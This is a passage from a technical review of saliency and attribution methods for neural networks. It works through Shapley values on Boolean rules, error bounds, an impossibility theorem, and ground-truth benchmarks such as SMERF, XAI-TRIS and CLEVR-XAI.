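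If *t* is absent from the input, the model takes the same branch as before, following *b* to *a*, and still outputs 1, but the map's scores change to ½ for *a*, ½ for *b* and 0 for *t*. A reader who compared the two maps might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using *t* and started using *b*.

The mixed baseball rule of Kim and colleagues relies on the glove if there is a hitter and on the bat otherwise. In a photograph with a hitter, a glove and a bat, the exact Shapley values are ½ for the glove, 0 for the hitter and ½ for the bat. The map highlights the bat, which is what a person hopes to see, even though the model is relying on the glove.

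The gradient does better at both points. For *a*, *b* and *t*, it is (1, 0, 0) when *t* is present and (1, 1, 0) when *t* is absent, so it never credits the unused branch. But like the other two methods, it scores *b* as 0 when all three features are present.

### Did *b* matter?

That 0 is correct if the question is what would happen if *b* alone changed. The model would use *t* instead of *a*, and since *t* is also present, the output would still be 1. But 0 is wrong if the question is which features the model used, since *b* determined that it would use *a*. *b* also matters for predicting further changes, because removing *a* changes the output to 0 when *b* is present but has no effect when *b* is absent. At this point, *b* influences the output only by changing the effects of *a* and *t*, which a single score for *b* cannot show.

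Some critics of Shapley values use logic to decide whether a feature is relevant. They count it as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. In the branching rule with all three features present, *a* and *b* together guarantee an output of 1 whatever *t* is, and *a* and *t* together guarantee it whatever *b* is. All three features are therefore relevant, so on this view it is right to give *t* credit and wrong to give *b* a 0.

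*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) searches for Boolean functions whose exact Shapley values conflict with this notion of relevance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists the kinds of conflict, which appear even in functions of four or fewer variables. An irrelevant feature can get a non-zero score, a relevant one can get 0, and both can happen on the same input.

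An irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value even in a function as simple as OR. Suppose *a* is present and *b* is absent, and the baseline is all four possible inputs, equally weighted. Since *a* guarantees the output by itself, *b* is irrelevant. The expected output is ¾ before either feature is known, and learning that *b* is absent lowers it to ½, a change of −¼. If *a* is already known, learning that *b* is absent changes nothing. The Shapley value of *b* is the average of these two changes, −⅛.

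The Shapley values in the Boolean counterexamples are calculated correctly. The −⅛, for example, measures how far learning *b* shifts the expected output. The counterexamples show that people mean several things by "matters", and that one score cannot capture them all once features interact.

### Would a better baseline help?

The map for exclusive-or is blank partly because of the choice of baseline. With all four possible inputs as the baseline, the expected output is ½, the actual output is 0, and each feature scores −¼. The other three rules also get distinct scores, with (⅜, ⅜) for AND, (⅛, ⅛) for OR, and (¼, ¼) for the average.

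This is an improvement, but most of the new information is in the sum of the scores. By completeness, that sum depends on the average output over the baseline, which differs between AND and OR. If software scales each heatmap by its largest score, the heatmaps for AND, OR and the average look the same again.

More importantly, any map a rule produces could still have come from an additive model. With this baseline, the weighted sum ¾*a* + ¾*b* − ½ outputs 1 when both features are present and averages ¼, as AND does, and its scores are also (⅜, ⅜). We can build such a sum for any rule by finding the rule's scores and adding separate one-feature functions that contribute those amounts. A complete and linear method must give both models the same map at that input, so a reader can't tell from such a map whether the features interacted, whatever the baseline.

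### Trained networks on logical tasks

Hand-written formulas don't show how saliency methods behave on networks that have learned such rules from data. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) trained small convolutional networks and Transformers on tasks built from logic gates. Each task fed the outputs of an AND gate, an OR gate and an exclusive-or gate into a final gate of one of these three types. The input also included a block of irrelevant values. The tasks were small enough to generate every possible input, from 256 to 65,536 per task. Schwenke and Atzmueller applied 12 saliency methods and focused on 233 networks that classified every held-out input correctly.

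They checked whether any input that was needed for the answer scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. Every method failed this check on some samples. The check is strict, since one misranked input counts as a failure however good the rest of the map is. Some failures may also be due to the networks. A network can classify every sample correctly while its numerical score still shifts slightly with the irrelevant values, and a faithful map of that score would then assign those values some importance.

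Schwenke and Atzmueller used another test that avoids part of this problem. They masked the low-scoring inputs, trained a new network on what was left, and looked for cases in which the same relevant values led to different answers. Such cases mean that the new network used information about the answer that the pattern of masking had left in the irrelevant inputs. This was rare on the simpler tasks for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and a sampling version of SHAP. On the hardest task, which had four possible values per input and exclusive-or as the final gate, it happened consistently with every method.

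This fits the hand-worked examples, where additive scores describe exclusive-or worse than any other rule. It also shows that a map's ranking can contain information about the answer in a form that no reader would recognise, because readers take a low score to mean "unimportant".

### How large the error must be

So far the complaint has been about particular methods. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, ask how well *any* set of scores could do, including scores that nobody has a formula for. They measure a map by whether its scores predict what happens when features go missing. For a set *S* of deleted features, the deletion error is the gap between the real fall in output and the fall that the scores predict:

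$$\text{DelErr}(S) = \Big|\,f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\,\Big|$$

The insertion error starts from an empty input instead and adds the features in *S*:

$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Big|\,f(\text{only } S) - f(0) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\,\Big|$$

You and colleagues add up these errors over all 2^d possible sets.

AND is the smallest case. Removing *a*, removing *b* and removing both each lower the output by 1. Perfect scores would need φ_a = 1, φ_b = 1 and φ_a + φ_b = 1, which is impossible. With (½, ½), the errors are ½, ½ and 0. With (1, 1), they are 0, 0 and 1. The total is 1 both times, and no other scores do better, because the three signed errors satisfy

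$$(1-\phi_a)+(1-\phi_b)-(1-\phi_a-\phi_b)=1$$

A method can only choose where to put the error.

For a product of *d* features, You and colleagues prove that the solution of a certain optimisation problem gives a lower bound on the total deletion error of any scores. They prove the same for the insertion error of the sum of two overlapping products. They conjecture that these bounds grow exponentially, based on exponential curves fitted to values they computed for up to 20 features.

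For a single product, a short calculation is enough when *d* is even. Averaging a set of scores over all reorderings of the features never increases the total error, so equal scores are as good as any. The best equal score turns out to be 2/*d*, and the smallest possible total is

$$\binom{d}{d/2}-1$$

This is 1 for two features, 5 for four, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty, so the growth is indeed close to exponential.

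These totals overstate the problem, because the number of sets doubles with every added feature and exceeds a million at twenty. The average error per set rises from 0.25 for two features to 0.31 for four, then falls to 0.25 for ten and 0.18 for twenty. But the prediction for removing a single feature, which is probably what most readers of a map have in mind, does get worse as features are added. In a product of twenty features, removing any one of them lowers the output by 1, while the Shapley value of each is 0.05.

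Insertion error is an even weaker measure of a map's quality, because a map of all zeros can do well on it. You et al. prove that such a map has a total insertion error of at most 1 on a single product, since the product stays at zero until the last feature is inserted. The error is also small for two overlapping products. If 18 features are split into three groups of six, with one product over the first and second groups and another over the second and third, the all-zero map has a total error of 128 across 262,144 sets of features.

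Both kinds of error disappear if each product gets one score for its whole group of features, which is the idea behind grouped attribution. The errors therefore come from requiring one score per feature, and a better formula for the scores would not remove them.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about complete and linear methods, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They treat reading a map as a hypothesis test. Someone wants to decide between two claims about a model, for example:

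- *H*₀: raising this feature slightly lowers the output.
- *H*₁: raising this feature slightly raises the output.

This person sees the scores φ(*f*) for one input and follows some procedure *h*, which gives the probability of choosing *H*₁ after seeing those scores. The procedure can be as clever as anyone likes, but it has access to nothing except the map. Its *sensitivity* is the lowest probability of choosing *H*₁ among all the models for which *H*₁ is true. Its *specificity* is the lowest probability of choosing *H*₀ among all the models for which *H*₀ is true:

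$$\text{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in H_1} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \text{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in H_0}\big[1-h(\phi(f))\big]$$

Someone who ignores the map and picks *H*₁ with probability 0.7 has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. A useful map should allow the two to add up to more than 1. According to the theorem, it can't:

$$\text{Spec}(h)\le 1-\text{Sens}(h)$$

The result assumes that the question is about the model's behaviour near the input and leaves its behaviour open somewhere that the baseline reaches. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave as required near the input and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this second condition.

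The idea of the proof is simple enough to carry out with one feature, *z*, whose value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. Here are three small functions that a ReLU network can compute:

$$f_1=z,\qquad f_2=3z-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac12),\qquad f_3=2z-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac12)$$

All three functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But at *z* = 1, *f*₁ is rising, *f*₂ is falling, and *f*₃ is flat, so we can't infer from the score how the output would respond to a small increase in *z*.

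Two models that behave identically near the input can also get scores with opposite signs. The function *z* + 10 ReLU(½ − *z*) is identical to *f*₁ for all values above ½, but its output at the baseline is 5, so its score is 1 − 5 = −4.

If the baseline is a sample of data, the construction bends the function where the sample lies until its average has the required value. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Adding the same functions of the other features to *f*₁ and *f*₂ gives those features the same scores in both models, so the two maps agree in every entry. The procedure *h* must then choose *H*₁ with the same probability *p* for both models, and so it chooses *H*₀ for the falling model with probability 1 − *p*. Sensitivity is therefore at most *p* and specificity at most 1 − *p*, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

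The models in this proof are sums of one-feature functions, so no features interact. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are supposed to handle this case well, and each score is exactly the feature's contribution relative to the baseline. But that contribution doesn't determine which way the output would move if the feature changed further. The condition here is on a single feature, whose effect depends on its own current value.

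Kumar and colleagues give an example of how this could mislead someone. Suppose a person's score is 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. A person with *x* = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, while the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of *x* is 2. Raising *x* further would lower the score, but the person could read a large positive value for a feature that is already above average as advice to raise it.

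The theorem does not apply to a reader who knows that the model is linear, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. Such a reader can work out the slope from the map, as with 3*a* + *b*. Few users of a neural network know this much about the model, and those who do have less need of a map.

### A question the gradient can answer

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, so it does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. If the gradient with respect to a feature exists and is not zero, its sign always shows whether a very small increase in that feature raises or lowers the output, so sensitivity and specificity for this question are both 1. The gradient is 1 for *f*₁ and −1 for *f*₂, so it distinguishes two models that Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot tell apart.

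The gradient is not a better explanation in general. It is 0 for *f*₃, whose output has levelled off, while scores from the complete methods still reflect the rise of 1 from the baseline. Problems arise when someone uses a score that measures the difference from a baseline to predict the effect of a small change, or the reverse. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once the question is precise, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can work better than an elaborate attribution method.

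### Are the bad cases rare?

Sensitivity and specificity are both defined as worst cases, so one difficult pair of models is enough to bring their sum down to 1. A critic could object that a procedure could be right about nearly every network people train and still score no better than guessing. Functions like *f*₂ might seldom occur outside proofs.

Bilodeau and colleagues reply with an average-case result. They show that for polynomials in one variable with random coefficients, at least a quarter of the time, the score's sign can incorrectly indicate whether the output is rising. Their proof uses a baseline whose average is 0.

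A quadratic model can produce such a figure. Suppose the model is *pz* + *qz*², the input is *z* = 1, and the baseline consists of −1 and 1 in equal shares. The output is *p* + *q* and its average over the baseline is *q*, so the score is *p*. The slope at the input is *p* + 2*q*. The score and the slope have opposite signs when *q* has the opposite sign to *p* and is more than half as large in magnitude. If *p* and *q* are drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around 0, they have opposite signs half the time, and *q* is large enough at least half the time. The score therefore has the wrong sign in at least a quarter of cases. For normally distributed coefficients, the figure is about 35 per cent.

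How often the signs of the score and the slope differ depends a good deal on the baseline. With a single baseline value of 0, the score becomes *p* + *q*, which follows the slope more closely, and the signs differ only about 10 per cent of the time for normally distributed coefficients. Random quadratics are also a poor model of trained networks. The result shows that failures don't need a carefully built function, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur in practice.

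Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on tabular and image data, then used attribution scores to infer how the output would respond to changes in a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it at all. They checked the answers by running the networks on altered inputs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often performed about as well as random guessing. Nobody had designed these networks to defeat a saliency method, so the problem in the worst-case theorem seems to arise in ordinary use too, at least for questions about local changes.

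One score per feature can still answer some questions about a network. Suppose a network reacts to a watermark and little else, with no second branch and nothing to cancel the watermark's effect. If the baseline is the same image without the watermark, only the watermark differs. A complete method that gives unchanged features a score of 0 must then attribute the entire change in output to the watermark. The theorem does not rule out this use, because the user is asking about the difference from the baseline, which is what the score measures.

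### A separate limit for correlated features

Despite its similar name, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different result. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking places every feature above or below every other, not that the scores add up to the output. If income and debt ratio carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely on income and the next on debt ratio, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking then has to change with the random seed. The paper surveys 77 public datasets and finds this instability in 68 per cent of them.

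This can happen with an additive model, in which each map is correct. The problem comes from choosing between several equally good models, whereas AND, OR and the branching rule cause problems within a single model. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits how much a reader can infer about a model's local behaviour from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues summarise it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both.

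## The experiment that varied the complexity of the model's reasoning

If one score per feature cannot describe a conditional rule, saliency maps should become less accurate when a network's answer depends on several objects instead of one. To test this, the experimenter must already know the networks' rules. Kim and colleagues therefore drew their own images, trained networks to follow seven rules of differing complexity, and checked the maps against the rules. They call the framework SMERF (Simulated Model Reasoning Evaluation Framework). Earlier experiments of this kind combined an object from one photograph with the background of another and covered only rules that rely on a single region.

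### The images and the seven rules

Each image is a black square of 64 × 64 pixels with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a big box of 10 × 10 pixels and a small box of 4 × 4 pixels. In the baseball example, the letter corresponds to the bat, the big box to the glove and the small box to the hitter. A person would expect the network to use the letter, so the boxes serve as spurious features.

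The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which makes 12 combinations. Kim and colleagues call the set of images that share a combination a *bucket*. A rule assigns each bucket the label 0 or 1.

| Rule | The label is 1 if | Buckets used | Buckets with both relevant and irrelevant objects | Lowest accuracy in any bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-FR | the big box is present | 12 | 5 | 100% |
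| Simple-NR | the letter is B | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| Complex-FR | both boxes are present | 12 | 2 | 96.8% |
| Complex-CR1 | with the small box: the big box is present; without it: the letter is B | 10 | 6 | 95% |
| Complex-CR2 | with the big box: the small box is present; without it: the letter is B | 10 | 6 | 91.3% |
| Complex-CR3 | with the small box: the letter is B; without it: the big box is present | 10 | 4 | 90% |
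| Complex-CR4 | with the big box: the letter is B; without it: the small box is present | 10 | 4 | 92.3% |

NR, FR and CR stand for no reliance, full reliance and conditional reliance on the spurious boxes. Complex-CR1 is the mixed baseball rule. Some rules don't give an answer for certain images without a letter, so Kim and colleagues left out those buckets.

### One rule from data to correct map

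In Complex-FR, an image gets the label 1 if it contains both boxes and 0 otherwise. Three of the twelve buckets have both boxes, with an A, a B or no letter. To balance the labels, Kim and colleagues generated 6,000 training images for each of these three buckets and 2,000 for each of the other nine, which gave 18,000 images per label. They trained a small convolutional network on these images and tested it on new ones from every bucket. The network made no mistakes in ten buckets. Its accuracy was 96.8 per cent on images with both boxes and an A, and 97.6 per cent on images with both boxes and a B.

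Comparing buckets that differ in one object shows what the network relies on. Adding the small box to an image with the big box changes the answer from 0 to 1, so the network must be using the small box. Swapping an A for a B hardly ever changes the answer, so it isn't using the letter.

The rule determines the correct map. If an image has both boxes, the map should highlight them and avoid the letter. If it has one box or none, Kim and colleagues consider no object relevant, so they don't compute a score for relevant objects.

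### Two ways to score a map

The more common measure is *intersection-over-union*, or IOU. Software blurs the map and keeps its *K* highest-scoring pixels, where *K* is the number of pixels in the relevant object. If *M* is the set of pixels kept and *G* is the object, then

$$\text{IOU} = \frac{|M\cap G|}{|M\cup G|}$$

An IOU of 1 means perfect overlap. Kim and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as correct and call this threshold lenient. Since *M* and *G* are the same size, an overlap of *m* pixels gives an IOU of *m*/(2*K* − *m*), which exceeds 0.5 only if *m* is more than two-thirds of *K*. For the big box, at least 67 of the top 100 pixels must fall inside.

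IOU uses only the top *K* pixels. Kim and colleagues give an example in which each pixel scores 1 in a relevant object of 247 pixels, 0.8 in an irrelevant object and 0.001 in the background. The top 247 pixels all lie in the relevant object, so its IOU is 1 and the irrelevant object's is 0, although a person would see two bright objects.

Their main measure is therefore the *attribution focus level*, or AFL, the share of the map's total score that falls within a region. Primary AFL (PAFL) is the share on relevant objects, and secondary AFL (SAFL) is the share on irrelevant ones, leaving out the background:

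$$\text{PAFL} = \frac{\sum_{i\in\text{relevant}}\phi_i}{\sum_i \phi_i}, \qquad \text{SAFL} = \frac{\sum_{i\in\text{irrelevant}}\phi_i}{\sum_i \phi_i}$$

In the example, PAFL is 0.75 and SAFL is 0.24. A method succeeds on a bucket if PAFL is above 0.5 and fails if SAFL is larger than PAFL. It may do neither if much of the score lands on the background.

Kim and colleagues tested 15 methods, counting variants separately. Eleven were the gradient, SmoothGrad, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, four versions of LRP and two of DeepLIFT. The other four were DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation, which change how gradients pass back through ReLUs; Deep Taylor Decomposition, which is related to LRP; and DeepSHAP, which uses DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values.

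### Results for the simple rules

Most methods passed on average when the rule used one object. The exceptions were the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation.

The black background probably explains part of this split. Neither input times gradient nor Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can highlight black pixels, so on these images both can highlight only the white objects, whatever the network has learned. The plain gradient can also highlight the background, which lowers its PAFL.

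Even for the better methods, PAFL fell and SAFL rose as more irrelevant objects appeared in the image, although the rule stayed the same. For the big-box rule, nearly all methods did worst when every object was present. IOU hardly changed, so the highest-scoring pixels mostly stayed in the right place while the rest of the map spread to the wrong places.

Only DeepLIFT with its "Rescale" rule succeeded for both simple rules in every bucket that contains both relevant and irrelevant objects. LRP-ε, which adds a small constant to the denominator of LRP's formula to keep the shares stable, also stayed above 0.5 in its worst bucket for the big-box rule.

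### Results for the complex rules

When the rule used several objects, PAFL fell for every method and SAFL rose, in some cases almost to 0.5. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT just about reached the threshold on average, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. No method reached an average IOU of 0.5.

Kim and colleagues found only one complete success, LRP-ε on Complex-FR, and it is a limited one because only two of that rule's buckets contain both relevant and irrelevant objects. For most pairings of a method with a complex rule, irrelevant objects got more of the score than relevant ones in over half the buckets.

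The most consistent failure was in Complex-CR2, where 13 of the 15 methods had their lowest PAFL on images with the big box and the letter B. When the big box is present, the rule depends on whether the small box is there, so the letter is irrelevant and the map should highlight the big box. Most methods gave more of the score to the letter. Classification errors don't explain this, since the network's accuracy on these images was 100 per cent.

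Integrated Gradients was among the best methods overall, yet it highlighted nearly every object under every rule. In one image, it made the big box look most important even when the network used only the letter. As a puzzle for a conference talk, Kim and colleagues showed one image with maps from four models and asked whether any of the models relied only on the letter. Two did, one used the big box, and one used both boxes. The puzzle illustrates the difficulty well, but it doesn't measure how often people would answer incorrectly.

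### How much of the drop is due to object size?

AFL adds up scores over pixels, so a large object gets a larger share than a small one with the same score per pixel. Suppose the letter covers 247 pixels, like the larger object in the example above. A map that gave the same score to every white pixel would contain no information about the rule, but its PAFL on Complex-CR2 would still vary widely:

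| Objects in the image | Relevant objects | PAFL of a uniform map | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and small box | Letter | 0.94 | most methods succeed |
| Letter and big box | Big box | 0.29 | all methods fall short |
| Letter and both boxes | Both boxes | 0.32 | all methods fall short |

The uniform map reproduces the pattern that Kim and colleagues observed, so some of the variation between buckets could come from the sizes of the objects. A map's success where the letter is relevant is therefore weak evidence that the map reflects the rule.

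But object size doesn't explain the difference between simple and complex rules. For an image with the big box and the letter B, the right answer is the big box under both Simple-FR and Complex-CR2, so only the network differs. DeepLIFT's Rescale variant succeeded on such images under the simple rule, where a uniform map would have scored only 0.29. Under Complex-CR2 it fell short, like every other method.

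Kim and colleagues also compared the average score per pixel, which removes the effect of size. Under the big-box rule, the relevant pixels scored higher in every bucket. Under the letter rule, irrelevant pixels occasionally scored slightly higher. Under the complex rules, they sometimes scored higher by a much larger margin.

### Other networks

The simple and complex conditions differed in network size and training data as well as in the rule. Small networks couldn't learn the complex rules to near-perfect accuracy, so Kim and colleagues used four convolutional layers for these instead of three, with more units in each. They also trained on 15,000 images per bucket for the conditional rules, compared with 2,000 for the simple ones. A sceptic could attribute the worse maps to the larger network or the longer training.

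The first explanation is unlikely, because both average and worst-case scores also fell when Kim and colleagues used AlexNet and VGG16 for all the rules. They left DeepLIFT out of this comparison because the software did not support one of the networks' layers, so the method that did best on the simple rules has been tested only on the smaller networks.

Grad-CAM's map is only as fine as the grid of the last convolutional layer. Each convolutional layer in the small networks roughly halves the grid's width, from 64 pixels to about 8 cells after three layers and 4 after four. One cell in the larger, four-layer network therefore covers about 16 × 16 pixels, sixteen times the area of the small box. Grad-CAM could not outline that box even if it identified the right cell, so part of its drop on the complex rules may come from the lower resolution.

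Kim and colleagues also trained networks to resist *adversarial attacks*, tiny image changes chosen to cause a wrong answer. Earlier research had suggested that gradient maps of such networks highlight spurious objects less. With this training, the gradient and SmoothGrad did better on the simple rules, but all methods still did worse on the complex rules than on the simple ones.

### Does accuracy prove the rule?

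The conclusions depend on the networks having learned the intended rules, which high accuracy alone does not guarantee. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both counted towards the label. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data while using only the objects at the edge. They concluded that a designer has to set a network's weights by hand to be sure which features it uses.

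SMERF is less prone to this problem because its images include the combinations that would reveal a shortcut. Under Complex-FR, a network that ignored the small box would give the same answer with and without it, so it would be wrong on about half of the images that contain the big box. Accuracy close to 100 per cent in every bucket rules this out.

It does not establish which *part* of an object the network uses. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network might recognise a square by its corners or straight lines. The outline of the big box makes up only 36 of its 100 pixels, and the black pixels just outside are also informative because they show where the box ends. A faithful map might therefore highlight the outline and the pixels around it. Its PAFL would then be worse, because scores just outside the box count as background, and its IOU could be worse too.

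The tests also cover only images in which each object is either fully present or absent. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over dimmed copies of the image, and the network could behave in any way on those copies. Under Simple-NR, Complex-CR1 and Complex-CR2, even the baseline, a black image, has no correct label. A method might accurately describe how the network responds to these unfamiliar inputs and still get a low score.

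The networks also did not follow the complex rules perfectly. Accuracy fell to 90 per cent for Complex-CR3 on images with both boxes and a B, so the network's answer contradicted the rule on one in ten of those images. A map of a wrong answer need not match the rule. This barely affects the main result, though, because the maps' worst failures under Complex-CR2 occurred where the network made no errors.

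### Which objects should a map highlight?

Kim and colleagues count every object that the rule depends on as relevant, including an object that only determines which other object to use. If both boxes are present under Complex-CR1, the network should use the big one because the small one is there, so the map should highlight both.

Kim and colleagues defined the correct map differently in an earlier version of the paper. It used a similar rule, in which a patch determined the answer if a "switch" was present and a letter determined it otherwise. When the switch was present, the correct map highlighted only the patch, even though the network also had to detect the switch. A correct map can reasonably show either everything the network had to check or only what determined the answer once the switch was detected.

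The published definition also treats similar images differently. If an image contains only the big box, Complex-FR and Complex-CR2 both label it 0 because the small box is missing. Yet the definition counts the big box as relevant under Complex-CR2 and nothing as relevant under Complex-FR. In both cases the absence of the small box decides the label, and a map has no obvious way to highlight that absence, since the box could have been anywhere.

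Methods that divide credit between features can fail this test even when they calculate the credit exactly. Complex-CR2 has the same form as the branching rule with *a*, *b* and *t*, so if the network treats a missing letter like an A, exact Shapley values for an image with both boxes and a B split the credit equally between the small box and the letter. PAFL is then exactly 0.5, just short of success. On images with only the big box and a B, the exact values are −½ and ½, so the letter and the box tie in magnitude. This explains why such methods have difficulty passing, but not why most of them gave the letter more credit than the box.

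*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) allows for more than one right answer. It distinguishes the smallest sets of inputs that are enough to determine a label from the larger set of all inputs that carry information about it. If neither box is present under Complex-FR, the absence of either one is enough for the label 0. A map that identified one absence would be sufficient, though identifying both would be more complete. SMERF doesn't score relevant objects in such images, so it doesn't have to choose between these standards, but its results provide little evidence about how well maps explain a negative answer that depends on something missing.

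### What the threshold hides

PAFL combines the scores on all relevant objects. Under Complex-FR, a map that put its whole score on the big box would have the best possible PAFL, 1, despite missing the small box. The same map would be perfect for Simple-FR, so a reader couldn't use it to tell the two rules apart. IOU has the same weakness. The boxes cover 116 pixels in total, and a map whose top 116 pixels include all of the big box and none of the small one has an IOU of 100/132, or 0.76.

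LRP-ε's success on Complex-FR therefore doesn't guarantee that its maps showed the model using both boxes. Checking this would require a separate score for each box.

A fixed threshold also ignores how far a score is from the cutoff, so PAFL values of 0.49 and 0.05 both fail, while 0.51 and 0.99 both pass. The comparison of worst buckets keeps more of this information, and the complex rules did much worse there too. The choice of 0.5 therefore probably did not create the main result, although it does affect how many methods appear to pass.

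### From toy images to real ones

Kim and colleagues argue that SMERF gives a rough upper bound on how well saliency methods work in practice. If a method can't find two white boxes on a black background, it is unlikely to do better in a cluttered photograph.

They tested this by changing the background. Random coloured noise lowered the worst-case PAFL for both kinds of rule. Photographs of baseball stadiums lowered scores more than noise did. In their worst buckets, all methods now scored far below 0.5, even for the simple rules. The networks themselves remained accurate, at 99 per cent on the simple rules and 93 to 99 per cent on the complex ones.

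Against stadium backgrounds, maps were still worse for complex rules than for simple ones, but the gap was smaller than on black. Scores for the simple rules had already fallen so far that added complexity had less room to lower them. Stadium backgrounds also remove the advantage that black pixels give to methods such as input times gradient, which may explain part of the general decline.

These results support the upper bound for boxes and letters on busier backgrounds, but it remains a guess for photographs in general. Grad-CAM may even work better on photographs, since an animal that fills a third of the image covers many cells of its grid, while the small box covers a fraction of one. SMERF also gives every combination of objects equal weight. If an image like the big box with a misleading B is rare in a real dataset, a method could do badly on that bucket and still work on most images.

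The results for complex reasoning matter more in practice if real networks often reason this way. BagNet's accuracy shows that most ImageNet photographs don't require a network to combine distant regions, and a network that relies on one local cue is closer to SMERF's simple rules. But a user who doesn't know a network's rule can't tell whether the simple or complex results apply, and the Integrated Gradients maps looked much the same for both.

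Kim and colleagues released their code so that others could add new rules and methods. Zhang and colleagues instead built their own tasks with hand-set networks, and Schwenke and Atzmueller built theirs with logic gates. These experiments can test whether saliency methods fail on other known rules, but they do not repeat the comparison in which Kim and colleagues measured a drop between one object and several.

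## What other tests with known answers show, and what counts as a right answer

If conditional rules make saliency maps less accurate, the decline that Kim and colleagues measured should also appear with other images, networks and scores. Other tests with known answers reproduce it only in part. However, their tasks differ in more than the complexity of the rule, and the researchers who built them disagree about which parts of the input a correct map should highlight.

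### Shapes hidden in noise

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, in 64 × 64-pixel images. They set four tasks, each with two classes.

| Task | What the image contains | What decides the class |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a T at the top left or an L at the bottom right, added to the background | which shape is present |
| Multiplicative | the same shapes in the same places, multiplied with the background | which shape is present |
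| Moving shapes | a T or an L anywhere, in any of four orientations | which shape is present |
| Exclusive-or | both shapes in fixed places, each lighter or darker than the background | whether both are light or both dark |

The background was independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other, or a photograph. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model on the linear task, and a fully connected network and a convolutional network on all four tasks. They then tested 16 saliency methods. A correct map had to highlight the pixels of the shapes. One of their metrics is the share of the map's total score that falls on those pixels, which is how Kim and colleagues calculated PAFL. Another measures how far the map's scores would have to move to cover the shapes exactly.

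For comparison, they also scored maps made without any model, including one from a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that responds wherever brightness changes abruptly. With smoothed noise in the background, this filter beat nearly all the saliency methods on the moving shapes and on exclusive-or. The smoothing probably helped, since it leaves a shape's outline as almost the only sharp edge. But the filter has no access to the network, so a high score on this test can't show that a map reflects the network's reasoning.

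The maps' accuracy did not fall steadily from the linear task to the others. Most methods did better on the multiplicative task than on the moving shapes, yet the convolutional network's maps for the moving shapes were among the best in the experiment. The fully connected network's maps for the same task were much worse, although both networks classified well.

The tasks also differed in how visible the shapes were. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes until the networks classified at least 80 per cent of images correctly, and moving shapes had to be far stronger to reach that level. With smoothed noise, the shape's weight in the mixture was 0.02 for the linear task and 0.375 for the moving shapes. Clark and colleagues warn that the good results on moving shapes are therefore less representative of real images, where objects usually stand out less.

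"Non-linear" is also not the same as "complex" in the sense of Kim and colleagues. In three of the four tasks one shape decides the class, so only exclusive-or makes the network combine separate regions. Even that task is easier for saliency methods than the exclusive-or that produced a blank map earlier. Let *s*_T and *s*_L be 1 for a light shape and −1 for a dark one. A model that outputs 1 when the shapes differ and 0 when they match computes

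$$f = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\, s_T s_L$$

Clark and colleagues used a baseline of 0, halfway between light and dark. If both shapes are light, the slope with respect to each is −½α along the path and averages −¼, so Integrated Gradients gives each shape a score of −¼, and the scores don't cancel. Because Clark and colleagues took absolute values, the map for a perfect model of this kind would highlight both shapes.

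The logic-gate tasks of Schwenke and Atzmueller fit the expected decline better, since every method had trouble with the task that ended in exclusive-or. But that task also required more inputs. They estimated that a perfect map would allow at least 80 per cent of the inputs to be hidden without losing the answer when the final gate was AND or OR, but only 40 per cent when it was exclusive-or. A method therefore had to rank about three times as many inputs above the irrelevant ones. Each input could also take more values in that task, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of interactions.

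Schwenke and Atzmueller also averaged the scores over all inputs and compared them with the importances from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The forest gave the irrelevant inputs very little importance, while the saliency methods often gave them considerable importance. Only three methods came close to the forest's pattern: Integrated Gradients, a sampling version of SHAP, and a method that shuffles feature values.

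### Questions about one object or several

The best evidence against a large decline comes from a test with more realistic images. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 solid objects, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The answer to each of their 39,761 simple questions depends on a single object. Their 100,000 complex questions involve comparisons, positions and combinations of conditions.

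For the complex questions, the narrowest answer key contains the objects the question has to single out, two on average. The table gives the average share of each map's total saliency that fell on the right objects when the network answered correctly.

| Method | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
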